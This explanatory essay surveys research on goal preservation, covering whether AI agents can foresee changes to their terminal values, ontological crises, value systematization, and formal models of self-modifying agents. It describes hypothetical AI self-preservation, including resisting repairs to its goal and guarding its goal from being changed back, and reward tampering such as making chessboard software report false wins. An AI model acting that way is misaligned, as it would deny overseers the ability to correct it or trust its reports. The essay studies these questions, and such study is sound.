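# Whether a goal-directed AI can tell that an action will change its terminal values

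## The question and the ideas it rests on

In AI safety research, goal preservation is the tendency of an agent to protect its goal from change. Suppose an AI system runs a factory and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It is about to study ten years of maintenance records so that its machines will break down less often. Studying them will reduce breakdowns, but it will also change what the system wants, from making paperclips to keeping the machines running even when they produce nothing. If the system knew this beforehand, it would have a good reason to leave the records alone, because a factory whose controller no longer cares about paperclips will make fewer of them. If it didn't know, it would study them. The best-known arguments about goal preservation start from an agent that already knows an action will change its goal. Whether an agent in the controller's position can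 know this is a separate question.

The answer matters for two problems that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) identifies on several research agendas. Reliability is the problem of building an agent that keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it. Corrigibility is the problem of whether an agent with a faulty goal will cooperate when people try to repair it. Guarding its goals well makes an agent more reliable but less corrigible. An agent that cannot tell which actions threaten its goals would guard them inconsistently. It might resist a repair that its engineers announce, but later read something that changes the same goal.

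### Agents, goals and utility functions

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects their results to serve its goals. For example, a chess robot might compare its legal moves and play the one it rates most likely to win. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro uses much the same definition and adds, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that it makes no difference whether the system consists of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Saying that such a system "wants" to win describes which results steer its choices, without implying that it has feelings.

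A terminal value (also called a terminal goal or final goal) is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it serves a terminal value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, illustrates the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with a person who wants chocolate and takes the car keys to drive to a shop that has some. Chocolate is the terminal value and having the keys is an instrumental goal, so when the person hears that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, they no longer have a reason to want the keys.

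A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the factory controller, the number could be the count of paperclips. A robot that wants to win at both chess and checkers needs a function that sets how many checkers wins are worth one chess win. An agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and an expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility.

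Omohundro expects advanced AI systems to acquire utility functions, but this is disputed. He relies on a theorem from economics, which shows that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources and get nothing in return. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who burns fuel going round in circles. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of his argument, replies that the theorem shows only that such an agent can be exploited in certain circumstances, not that it will be driven to reform itself, and that real agents can only approximate the ideal. This is correct, but it does not defeat the argument for goal preservation, which requires only an agent that picks actions by their expected results. However, an agent with no explicit utility function has no single place to look up what it wants.

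### Why an agent would protect its goals

The informal argument has two main sources. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He called this tendency a "drive", meaning only that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called it goal-content integrity. He finds the word "drive" misleading. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, and nobody supposes that they feel an urge to do it. The steps of the argument are as follows.

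1. The agent chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its present terminal values.
2. What the agent does in the future will depend on the terminal values it has then.
3. An agent that keeps its present terminal values will therefore do more to fulfil them than an agent that has lost them.
4. So an action that replaces those values will, other things being equal, leave them less fulfilled.
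5. An agent that expects an action to have this effect has a reason, by its present values, to avoid it.

The agent's reason for protecting its goal is instrumental, so the argument does not require the agent to cherish that goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a chess robot that resists an added interest in checkers because it would then play less chess. The argument does not cover instrumental goals, which, as Bostrom notes, an intelligent agent will change routinely as it learns more.

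Both writers allow exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a terminal value, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might delete a part of its utility function if storing that part uses more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. It might already want to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. Omohundro imagines an impoverished system that accepts payment to make promoting a marketer's products one of its goals, and *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) is entirely about deliberate change. These cases limit how often an agent will refuse a change it foresees, which later writers have treated mathematically. But they still assume that the agent can tell how its values will change, since it knows which values it is giving up and which it is getting.

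### The label on the pill

Yudkowsky's illustration of the argument is better known than the argument itself. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he does not want people to die, knows what the pill does, and can see that he would kill people if he took it.

The example assumes that the pill is labeled, so Gandhi knows what it would do. If he is given the same pill unmarked and told that it is for his headache, he may well swallow it. His pacifism is as firm as before and his reasoning from it is as good, but he doesn't know what the pill does. Omohundro's examples also assume that the agent knows what the change would do. The chess robot understands that the proposed change would add checkers to its goals, and an agent that loves books easily sees what is wrong with an arsonist's suggestion that it should want to burn them.

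A label can change whether the controller accepts an upgrade. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 paperclips a year and an upgrade would raise this to 120,000, but with probability *p* the upgrade will leave the controller wanting staples, after which it makes no paperclips at all. Expected output with the upgrade is then (1 − *p*) × 120,000, so the controller should accept only if *p* is below one in six. With a label like the one on Gandhi's pill, the controller would know that *p* is 1. Without a label, it has to estimate *p* itself, and if it has never considered that the upgrade might change its goal, it calculates as though *p* were 0. It then expects 120,000 paperclips and accepts, even if the true value is 1 and even though it wants to protect its goal.

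Reading a manual, practising a task and talking to a customer can all alter a system that learns, but nothing marks these actions as changes to its terminal values. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, considers agents that update their values "on the job", and warns that their current values will have ample opportunity to influence the update. Such an agent has a motive to steer the update, but it can do so on purpose only to the extent that it knows which of its actions feed into it. An agent that builds a successor faces a similar difficulty, since it must judge what goals another system will have. Omohundro expects systems to be more certain of their own commitment to their utility function than of anyone else's. Even if this is true, an agent can be more certain about itself and still be wrong.

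Omohundro's talk makes goal preservation conditional on the system having "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". He also argues that a self-modification that subtly altered the system's goals could ruin its entire future, as judged by its present goals. The system will therefore deliberate carefully before modifying itself and try to understand itself in detail, so on this view a capable agent would work out for itself which actions would change its goals.

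That is plausible for one class of actions. An agent that rewrites its own code at least knows that it is working on the thing that holds its goals, and it can slow down. It gets no such warning from the maintenance records. Besides, an agent with a reason to acquire an accurate self-model (accurate beliefs about its own values, its reasoning and the way it learns) still has to build one by studying itself. That is more learning, and in the meantime the agent has to act on the self-model it already has.

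### Four abilities

An agent needs four abilities to tell that an action will change its terminal values. It must know its present terminal values, predict what the action will do to them, recognise the predicted result as a change in terminal values rather than something more ordinary, and do all this while it can still choose otherwise. It can lack any one of these abilities while having the other three. An agent with all four has foresight, which means it knows before acting that the action will change its terminal values. Noticing the change during or after the action is detection.

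It is perhaps easiest to take for granted that an agent knows its present values. A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, mentions a simple chess program that tries to maximise the value of its pieces three turns ahead. Winning is its terminal value, but only implicitly. A more capable agent with the same design might read its own code, find a rule for counting pieces but no line about winning, and conclude that it wants pieces. If an engineer then offered a rewrite that would make it hoard pieces for their own sake, even where hoarding loses the game, the agent could predict the effect correctly, understand that hoarding and winning are different terminal values, and have plenty of time to decide. It could still accept, because the new goal matches the one it believes it already has. Omohundro thinks that designers may well leave goals implicit in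 this way at first, "buried, encoded in an algorithm". People may have the same problem. Bostrom suggests that they often seem happy to let their values drift because they do not know precisely what those values are.

Suppose the factory controller has no deadline and can look up its goal, stated in plain words, at any time. It would recognise "keep the machines running" as a different terminal value if anyone named it. But it cannot forecast whether it will come to hold that value, because its learning procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers in response to the maintenance records, and it can only find out where those numbers will end up by running the procedure. Some human changes are easier to foresee. In Bostrom's example, people who decide to have a child may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even if they do not much like children now. Someone who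 starts going to church for the music and becomes a believer may not have predicted the change, and this kind of case offers an analogy for artificial agents.

An agent can predict its future behavior perfectly and still fail to recognize that its terminal values will change. Suppose the controller has a flawless simulator, which shows that after reading the records it will spend its days keeping the machines running. The controller knows that it wants paperclips, and it has time to deliberate. But running machines make paperclips, so it classifies the new concern as an instrumental goal, a routine adjustment that goal preservation doesn't prevent. The simulator even shows the machines running empty on a day when the wire has run out, and the controller explains this as a sensible habit of keeping them warm. In fact, running them empty shows that the new goal is terminal, because an agent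 that wanted running machines only for the sake of paperclips would switch them off, just as the person in Yudkowsky's example has no use for the keys once the chocolate has gone.

Finally, the controller may be able to do everything required, but too slowly. Suppose a software update takes forty minutes to install, and the controller starts an hour-long check when the installation begins. The check correctly finds that the update replaces paperclips with staples as the goal, but the agent that receives this result already wants staples. It has no reason to reverse the update, and by the argument for goal preservation it now has a reason to protect the goal it acquired twenty minutes earlier. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* gives a human parallel, in which someone tries to reconcile a belief in preserving cultures with a belief in individual freedom. The task becomes much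 easier if the person drops one of the two, and the dropped value is unlikely ever to return.

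## What counts as a change of terminal values

An agent that mistakes a new terminal value for a routine adjustment has no reason to resist it, so it needs some way to tell value change from the other things that alter its conduct. For an expected-utility maximiser there is an exact test. As a formula, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where P stands for probability, U for utility and *o* for each possible outcome. Learning can alter P, U or both. The agent's terminal values have changed only if U has changed in a way that alters how it would rank some pair of actions. Doubling every utility, or adding ten to each, makes no difference, because the ranking stays the same.

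The test is whether the agent's earlier self, given every fact its later self has learned, would make the same choices as the later self. Suppose the paperclip factory's controller switches from steel wire to brass because it finds that brass jams the machines less often. Its earlier self would also have switched if it had known this, so the controller has only learned a better means to the same end.

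Other changes are harder to distinguish from value change. The agent may discover that the world doesn't contain the things its goal mentions, and have to reinterpret the goal. It may revise a value because it accepts a reason for doing so. Or it may find that it had been wrong about what it valued.

### Means that become ends

Means and ends are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose two people save money every month, one to pay for retirement and the other because he likes having it. If a doctor gave each of them six months to live, the first would start spending and the second would go on saving, but until then their bank statements look the same. A third person saves out of habit and stops as soon as a friend asks what the money is for. He had stopped checking whether he still needed the money, but he never valued it for its own sake.

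The first saver can turn into the second without deciding to. Herd, Read and colleagues (2018) explain in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that things that predict a reward become rewarding themselves through association, which is how people come to pursue wealth or collect stamps. When that happens, U has changed, although the person's behavior may stay the same for years.

Training could have a similar effect on an AI system. *Value systematization*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes a possible case. An AI has learned to value acquiring resources, and its developers then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money now earns as much reward as wanting resources. If wanting money is also simpler, training may leave the AI valuing only money. An AI that predicted its own behavior in those settings would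 be correct but find no sign of the change. To detect it, the AI would have to predict what it would do in a different setting, such as one where someone offered it land.

### Goals in outdated concepts

The equation assumes that the list of possible outcomes stays the same. In computer science, an agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains, and a capable agent will replace its ontology as it learns. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, in which case its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model. This mismatch is called an ontological crisis. Physicists worked out how to carry the concept of temperature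 over into quantum theory, but the agent's old utility function doesn't specify how to do so.

De Blanc's remedy is to translate each state in the new model back into states of the old one and look up the utility there. He tried it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to be at the right end. The agent can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places.

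His program searches for two translations, one from the new model to the old and one from the old to the new, that make the two models' predictions match as closely as possible about where each step leads and what the agent will see. It starts from random guesses and improves them gradually. The best of ten runs gave the mapping below. The third column applies the mapping to the agent's actual goal, and the fourth applies it to an invented goal of standing one place short of the right end.

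| New place | Matching old place | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Each new utility is an average of old utilities, weighted by how strongly the new place matches each old place. With the invented goal, new place 3 gets a utility of roughly 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

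The agent that wants to be at the right end keeps its goal, because both models have a right end and the agent can see when it is there. The agent with the invented goal now treats the middle of the corridor as half-good, though no place was half-good to it before. It prefers the middle to the left end and would give up a small chance of reaching place 4 for a certainty of reaching the middle. Its old goal allowed these preferences but did not require them. Under another reasonable reading of "one place short of the end", the middle would have no value.

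De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. His program also produced different mappings from different starting points, so two copies of one agent could in principle make the same discovery and end up with different goals. An agent wouldn't need a mapping if it cared only about its own sensory inputs, because a new theory of the world doesn't replace those. But as de Blanc points out, its designers care about the outside world, and the agent might learn to manipulate its inputs instead.

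Even an intelligent reading of the old goal sometimes leaves the agent with incompatible options. For example, an agent that wants as much pleasure over time as possible might learn about relativity. A fast-moving person ages more slowly than people who stay put, so "over time" could mean by the traveller's clock or by the clocks at home. A happy person lasts longer at high speed by the home clocks, which is a reason to put happy people in fast spaceships. But she has less pleasure by her own clock before any given date at home, which is a reason to keep her still. The agent had only ever imagined one clock, so its old goal doesn't specify which to use.

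Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, discusses a goal that can't be translated because its object doesn't exist. An agent sets out to find its owner's sister and discovers that the owner never had one. If the agent drops the search, it has only learned a fact, but if it decides to find a cousin instead, it has adopted a goal that nobody gave it.

Reinterpreting a goal clearly changes an agent's values when it reverses a preference that the old goal determined. When the old goal didn't determine a preference, the agent has to add one, and whether to call the addition a new value or the proper meaning of the old goal is partly a choice of words. An agent checking for value change may make that choice without noticing.

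### How curing one kind of change can worsen another

Herd and colleagues divide changes in an agent's "effective" goals into four kinds. In motivation drift, the agent's preferences themselves change, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the agent's understanding of the world changes, which alters how it applies its goals. For example, someone might decide that cows count as pets and begin protecting them. The other two kinds are deliberate. In motivation hacking, an agent edits its own motivation system to make its goals easier to satisfy. In representation hacking, it alters its picture of the world for the same purpose. For example, an agent that values fluffy bunnies might settle for simulated ones because they are easier to keep.

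"Effective goals" is a broader category than terminal values. Someone who wants good food for its own sake and comes to enjoy mushrooms may have the same terminal value as before, with one more way to satisfy it. The cow case is harder to classify because the person's principle is still "protect pets", but a farmer would certainly say something had changed.

Herd and colleagues argue that preventing one kind of goal change can make another more dangerous. The obvious way to prevent motivation drift is to hardwire the goal, so that the agent traces every action back to it and never comes to value a means as an end. The agent's behavior then depends entirely on how that one goal is defined. A standard example in the AI safety literature is an agent built to make as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that researchers chose diamond because it seems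 easy to define, as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Even that definition can fail. Suppose the programmers treated carbon atoms as basic objects, and the agent then discovers that atoms have parts. About one carbon atom in a hundred has an extra neutron in its nucleus. A chemist would still call it carbon, but the agent's definition doesn't mention neutrons, so it doesn't settle whether these atoms count. If the agent decides that "carbon" always meant only the more common kind, it will treat ordinary diamonds as impure and, with no other goal to limit the effort, may spend its resources sorting atoms.

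People seem to have some protection against this. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who helps the poor because the Bible tells her to and later stops believing in God. She may well keep helping them and justify it by common decency instead. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* is bleaker about losing one's faith: a believer's goals may suddenly seem like nonsense, and she has to rebuild her preferences. Both can happen to the same person, who might keep volunteering at a soup kitchen but stop going to Sunday services.

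Herd and colleagues suggest that she continues to value helping the poor because it became rewarding in its own right while she still believed in God. If she had valued it only as a way of obeying God, she should have stopped valuing it when she lost her faith. On this explanation, her terminal values changed years before she lost her faith, and the loss only revealed the change. The same process that protected this value causes motivation drift, so designers who hardwire a goal to stop the drift also remove the protection.

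An agent whose values spread by association is also easier to tempt into hacking itself. Herd and colleagues imagine an implant that gives its owner constant ecstasy, with breaks only for meals and other necessities. A person who judged the implant by her present goals would refuse it, because she would stop pursuing them. But someone who has enjoyed new pleasures before may have come to value new pleasures in themselves, and the implant would then appeal to her even by her present standards.

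The dilemma depends on what Herd and colleagues present as a hypothesis about human motivation, and their remedies make the dilemma less severe. An agent could check its interpretation of a goal with people, although it would also have to interpret the instruction to check. It could also choose its thoughts by quick association and use careful prediction only for its actions. Still, the distinction between drift and hacking is important for foresight, because only an agent that deliberately edits itself has a warning that its goals are at stake.

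### Reasons and simpler values

People also change their values by thinking about them. Revising a terminal value counts as a value change here even if the agent approves, but it isn't value drift if the agent chose it or would have approved beforehand. If the reason for the revision comes from a deeper value, there may be no terminal change. For example, someone who gives up meat after learning how farms treat animals, because he wants animals not to suffer, has learned a fact but kept the same terminal value.

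Arguments with many steps are a harder case. An agent may accept each of ten steps in turn and reach a conclusion that it would have rejected with horror at the start. If following the best ethical argument was already one of its terminal values, it would have approved of going wherever the argument led. If not, it has undergone value drift, even though it had a reason for every step.

Ngo uses "value systematization" to mean an agent coming to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it to physics, where Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity. Just as a scientist weighs a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data, an agent systematizing its values weighs simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for keeping the values it has. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Many utilitarians start with much the same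 moral intuitions as everyone else, such as that stealing and breaking promises are wrong, and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Other people turn many separate worries about damage to nature into environmentalism.

An AI assistant might begin by valuing confidentiality and kindness separately, each for its own sake. It then notices that both usually do people good, and it comes to value only people's good. It still keeps nearly every secret it would have kept before. But confidentiality is now only instrumental, so the assistant will tell a stranger a dead user's secret if doing so would mildly please the stranger and hurt nobody, whereas before the change it would have stayed silent.

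Systematization can lead to good values or bad ones. Ngo lists "doing what the human would have wanted" among the values an AI might reach from obedience and human morality, but he also suggests that curiosity and a taste for new tools might merge into a desire for power over the world. He thinks such shifts would be hard to predict or detect. The old values and the new one agree in most familiar situations, and the difference may show only in a situation the AI hasn't met before.

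His account is a sketch. It uses human examples and imagined AI ones, but no observed case in an AI system. Conservatism might also prevent the more extreme versions, because an AI that cared about its present values would hesitate to trade them for something it found alien. But this only helps if the new value looks alien, and the assistant's new value looks like a better statement of what it already believed.

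### Whether learned systems have fixed values

Talk of a change in terminal values suggests that the agent has a definite set of them to begin with. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist questions this in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, complaining that writers on AI safety tend to assume an advanced AI will have a "wrapper", a single terminal goal that directs all the AI's abilities from above and that nothing inside the AI can alter. Humans don't seem to have one. We plan, prove theorems and play chess without a fixed goal behind it all, and we often welcome changes in what we want. The argument for goal preservation doesn't explain why a trained system would have a wrapper, because it assumes an agent that already has a goal to protect.

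According to one reply in the discussion, goals may start out unstable and settle later, because a system that keeps changing direction wastes effort. The reply's analogy is Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon and then wants different things. Human Alice will try to chain up the werewolf, and the werewolf will undo her work. Both would do better to agree on a compromise goal and stick to it.

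Nostalgebraist doubts that a fixed goal makes a system more effective. When people delegate work, they usually want small steps and regular checks, since relentlessly pursuing one stated target tends to produce extreme results that nobody wanted. An AI without a fixed goal could see the same danger in turning itself into a maximiser. Another participant replied that such an AI might still decide to do so if it had unlimited time and every guarantee, so the problem is only postponed. A later commenter expected any pull towards such a fixed goal to be tiny compared with the pull towards goals that people actively specify. Both sides argue mostly from analogies with people and organisations, so the question remains open.

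One participant proposed defining an agent's utility function to include the process by which its preferences develop, so that the function never changes and the problem does not arise. A nine-year-old boy with no interest in girls may have a great deal five years later, but under this definition his utility function is the same at both ages. The definition keeps the mathematics simple, but it is too broad. Its proposer accepted that the function would have to cover even the processes that produce cosmic rays, since a cosmic ray might strike the boy's brain and alter his preferences. By the same reasoning, a pill that turned Gandhi into a murderer would not change his utility function.

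An agent whose values will be different next month still has values today and may have reason to protect them, so goal preservation doesn't require a permanent goal. But if its values vary with the situation, as they may in learned systems according to another reply, the test for value change is stricter. A woman who is generous at home and ruthless at work doesn't change her values each time she goes to work. Her values change only if the overall pattern does, for example if she becomes ruthless at home too. She could foresee such a change only if she knew the pattern.

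### Being mistaken about one's own goal

A man believes he is training as a doctor to help the sick. When his father dies, he loses all interest in medicine. Looking back, he notices that he worked hard only in the terms when his father asked about his marks. He seems to have discovered what he valued all along, since wanting his father's approval explains his earlier choices better than wanting to help the sick does. If he had worked equally hard in every term, the same loss of interest could just as well be a change in his terminal values.

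Sometimes an agent has no definite terminal values to discover. Ngo mentions a politician who promises to govern well and thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning. She may say she has found out what she really wanted, but she may equally have decided for the first time, when she no longer had to keep her promise.

In 2025 Herd argued that agents built on language models, the systems behind chat assistants, could be mistaken about their top-level goal. Suppose a user asks such an agent to repair a program. The agent treats the repair as its primary goal, but it would have taken up a different task just as readily if the user had asked, so repairing this program isn't its terminal value. Whatever leads it to take up tasks is implicit in the millions of numbers that training adjusted. Several goals could explain its behavior so far, such as following instructions, pleasing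 users or doing whatever would have counted as success in training. An agent that handles long tasks well must often ask what a step is for. If it asks this about the user's request, it will be asking about its own goals, and it may conclude that it never needed to follow instructions.

One reader objected that thinking about a goal is different from changing it. People can question why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty, and developers have trained language models very thoroughly to follow instructions. Herd replied that hunger strikers still feel hunger but act on a goal they have reasoned themselves into, and sometimes die for it. The example shows that an adopted goal can override a built-in one, but not that the built-in one has disappeared. Herd accepts that "changing goals" is a loose description of such cases, and in September 2025 he knew of no experiment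 that directly tested how a model is affected by reasoning about its goals.

Even so, the argument raises a difficulty for foresight, because an agent could change its terminal values by trying to find out what they are. If it wrongly concludes that it has always wanted something, it may start acting on that conclusion, remember having done so, and eventually want that thing for its own sake.

### When an agent mistakes change for understanding

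Suppose the assistant that values confidentiality and kindness is about to study ethics and can simulate how it would then handle 1,000 requests. In 997 of them its conduct stays the same, but in the other three it repeats a secret that it would now keep. When it asks about those three, its simulated future self explains that confidentiality was only ever a way of doing people good. The future self would say this whether it had come to understand its values better or had lost one of them.

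The assistant could try the test for value change by telling its present self every fact about the three cases and asking what it would do. If it would still keep the secrets, the facts don't explain the difference, and confidentiality has stopped being a terminal value. But the assistant may instead take its reluctance as a sign that it hasn't understood the argument yet. In that case it will expect the lessons to improve its judgement, and the argument for goal preservation gives it no reason to avoid them.

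## When an agent that foresees a change will avoid it

Suppose the factory's controller, unlike the assistant studying ethics, knows that a certain action today will make it want staples instead of paperclips tomorrow. According to the informal argument for goal preservation, it will refuse to take that action. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that the agent's choice also depends on how it values its future. Some agents that fully understood the change would make it at the first opportunity.

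### Actions that rewrite the agent

In their model, the agent takes an action at each time step *t* and receives a percept, which is whatever it observes next. Its history is all its actions and percepts so far. A policy, written π (pi), is a rule that picks the next action for every possible history. A belief, written ρ (rho), gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the action the agent has just taken.

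A utility function *u* scores each history between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies each future score by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, and then adds up the results over all future steps. With γ = 0.9, a score of 1 is worth 0.9 one step from now and about 0.35 ten steps from now. The total can be at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

To let the agent modify itself, Everitt and colleagues give every action two parts. One part does something in the world, such as moving a chess piece. The other part selects the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step, and the agent can stay unchanged by selecting the one it already has. This also covers changes made without programming, such as when a Mars rover changes its later policy by driving into a rock and damaging its computer.

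The agent selects a new policy by name. The names could be computer programs, and an interpreter, written ι (iota), turns each program into the policy it stands for. The agent knows what the interpreter will do with each name, so it knows which policy it would get from each choice. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the agent knows how its actions will modify it, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

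Ordinary learning also doesn't count as modifying a policy under the paper's definition. A program that adjusts its moves after each game of chess keeps the same policy, because a single rule, "respond to this history with that move", can describe everything it does from the first game to the last. If the controller studies ten years of maintenance records and ends up running the machines for their own sake, one fixed policy can describe that too, so the change wouldn't count as a modification in the model.

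### Three ways to value the future

An agent in this model can calculate the value *Q* of an action *a* at step *t* in three ways:

Hedonistic: *Q*(*a*) = E_ig [ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₖ₊₁(hₖ) ]

Ignorant: *Q*(*a*) = E_ig [ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ) ]

Realistic: *Q*(*a*) = E_re [ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ) ]

The sum runs over every step *k* from *t* onwards, and hₖ is the history up to and including step *k*, without the record of self-modifications. The agent's present utility function is uₜ, and uₖ₊₁ is the one it will have just after step *k*. E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures. For E_ig, the agent calculates these probabilities as if its present policy will keep choosing all its actions. For E_re, it uses the policy it will actually have at each step.

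A hedonistic agent judges each moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Everitt and colleagues imagine a highly intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function, by submitting a command instead of a move, with one that gives every situation a score of 1. With γ = 0.9, the hedonistic formula then gives the program the maximum total of 10 whatever happens on the board. The program foresees this and submits the command because of it, so foresight doesn't protect its original goal. Afterwards it may not care whether it wins or loses, and in the worst case it will care only about surviving and stopping anyone from changing it back.

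An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal but doesn't account for how a modification would affect its later actions. Everitt and colleagues prove that it gives an action the same value whichever modification comes with it. It therefore has no reason to damage itself or to avoid doing so, and it may do so by accident. The name "ignorant" is slightly misleading, because an agent could have a detailed and accurate picture of how its actions affect it and still leave this out when choosing what to do.

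A realistic agent judges the future by its present goal and also takes into account what its modified self will do. For this agent Everitt and colleagues prove that

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

where π₁ is the agent's original policy, πₜ is the policy it has at step *t*, *h* is the history that has led there, and Q₁ is the realistic value of an action by the agent's original utility function. In other words, however often the agent has rewritten itself, it still chooses actions as good by its original goal as the ones its original policy would have chosen.

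The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is about to select a new policy that would respond badly to one percept. The model gives every percept some chance of occurring, so the new policy has a lower expected value than the original. The original policy is still available, so an agent that chooses optimally will not select the new one. The proof rules out only harmful modifications, so the agent may still rewrite its code to run faster.

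In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) had already argued that, under some usual assumptions, agents will not choose to modify their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues point out that he established only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent can either leave itself alone or wreck itself without losing anything by its own calculation. For a realistic agent, every optimal policy avoids wrecking the agent.

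The guarantee that an agent won't change its goal doesn't cover the information it receives. A realistic chess program would leave its utility function alone, but it might tamper with the chessboard software to make it report a win. Such an agent would also defend a faulty goal as firmly as a good one. If its designers gave it a rough first version of their values and planned for it to learn a better version over time, it would prefer to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

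### Five clips against a hundred

Suppose the controller can either make 100 paperclips later or take an action that produces 5 at once and changes its goal to making staples. For simplicity, we count utility in clips and ignore discounting. The hedonistic controller in the table could make 300 staples in the time it takes to make 100 clips, and after the change it would value each staple as much as it now values a clip.

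| Controller | Value of taking the action | Value of declining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 300 | 100 | Takes it |
| Ignorant | 5 + 100 = 105 | 100 | Takes it |
| Realistic, certain of the swap | 5 | 100 | Declines |
| Realistic, gives the swap probability *q* | 5 + (1 − *q*) × 100 | 100 | Takes it if *q* is below 0.05 |

The ignorant controller expects to go on making clips after the swap, so it counts the 5 clips as a bonus. The realistic controller sees that they are all it will get. But seeing this depends on knowing that the action will swap its goal. If it thinks the probability of a swap is only 0.01, it values the action at 104 clips and takes it. If the swap was in fact certain, it ends up with 5 clips, like the ignorant controller, because it put the wrong probability into the correct formula.

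In general, if an action gains *g* clips now and puts *L* later clips at risk, a realistic controller takes it whenever its estimate of *q* is below *g*/*L*. A controller with 10,000 clips ahead of it would take the 5 clips only if it thought the probability of a swap was below 0.0005. So an agent with more to lose will refuse at a lower estimate of *q*, but an agent whose estimate is zero will take the action however much it has to lose.

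Unlike the agent in the example, the agent in Everitt and colleagues' model can combine any action in the world with any modification, including none. It would take the 5 clips, keep its goal and finish with 105, so it never has to give anything up to keep its goal. They add that real agents will have fewer opportunities to modify themselves, and conclude that their result applies to those agents too. That holds if the agent only lacks opportunities to change, but an agent with fewer options may also be unable to take some actions without changing its goal. If the controller can't study the maintenance records without coming to value running machines, it has to choose between the knowledge and its current goal.

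A realistic agent in this position will sometimes knowingly give up its goal. If the action produced 120 clips at once instead of 5, the controller would take it, because 120 clips followed by none are better than 100. Heavy discounting can have the same effect. If γ is 0.9 and the 100 clips arrive 29 steps from now, they are worth only about 4.7 clips today, so the controller prefers the 5. In both cases the action scores higher under the controller's paperclip utility function, but its designers may be surprised when it later makes staples instead.

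### How small errors grow

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent is a perfect optimiser, meaning that it never misses the action with the highest expected utility. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the rest of the model and examined agents that fall slightly short. They call an agent an ε-optimiser (ε, epsilon, is usually a small number) if the expected value of its choices is at most ε below the best it could achieve. They prove that if such an agent can modify itself, the value it stands to lose from step *t* onwards may be as large as the smaller of

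ε / γᵗ⁻¹ and 1 / (1 − γ)

The second of these is the most the agent can lose. The first comes from discounting. Viewed from step 1, a loss of size δ (delta) that begins at step *t* counts only as γᵗ⁻¹ × δ. If the agent's choices may fall short by ε at step 1, they can include a later loss of up to ε / γᵗ⁻¹, which grows exponentially with *t*. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss can be about 0.1 if it begins at step 23, about 1 if it begins at step 45, and the full 10 if it begins at step 67 or later.

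To show that losses of this size are possible, Tětek and colleagues construct an endless chain of policies in which each selects the next as its successor. The early policies all act well, but from a certain step onwards every policy takes the worst action available. The collapse happens so late that discounting makes its effect on the expected value at the first step tiny, so an agent that starts the chain is still within ε of perfect.

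This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every imperfect agent to perform so badly. By its own measure, the agent loses no more than ε. The result should worry people who care about the distant future as much as the near future and who gave the agent a discount factor only to keep its calculations manageable. The result also depends on which agents Tětek and colleagues compare. Their non-modifying agent stays within ε of the best in every situation it reaches, but their self-modifying agent has to do so only at the start. An agent with a fixed policy could also neglect the distant future if its designers checked it only at the first step.

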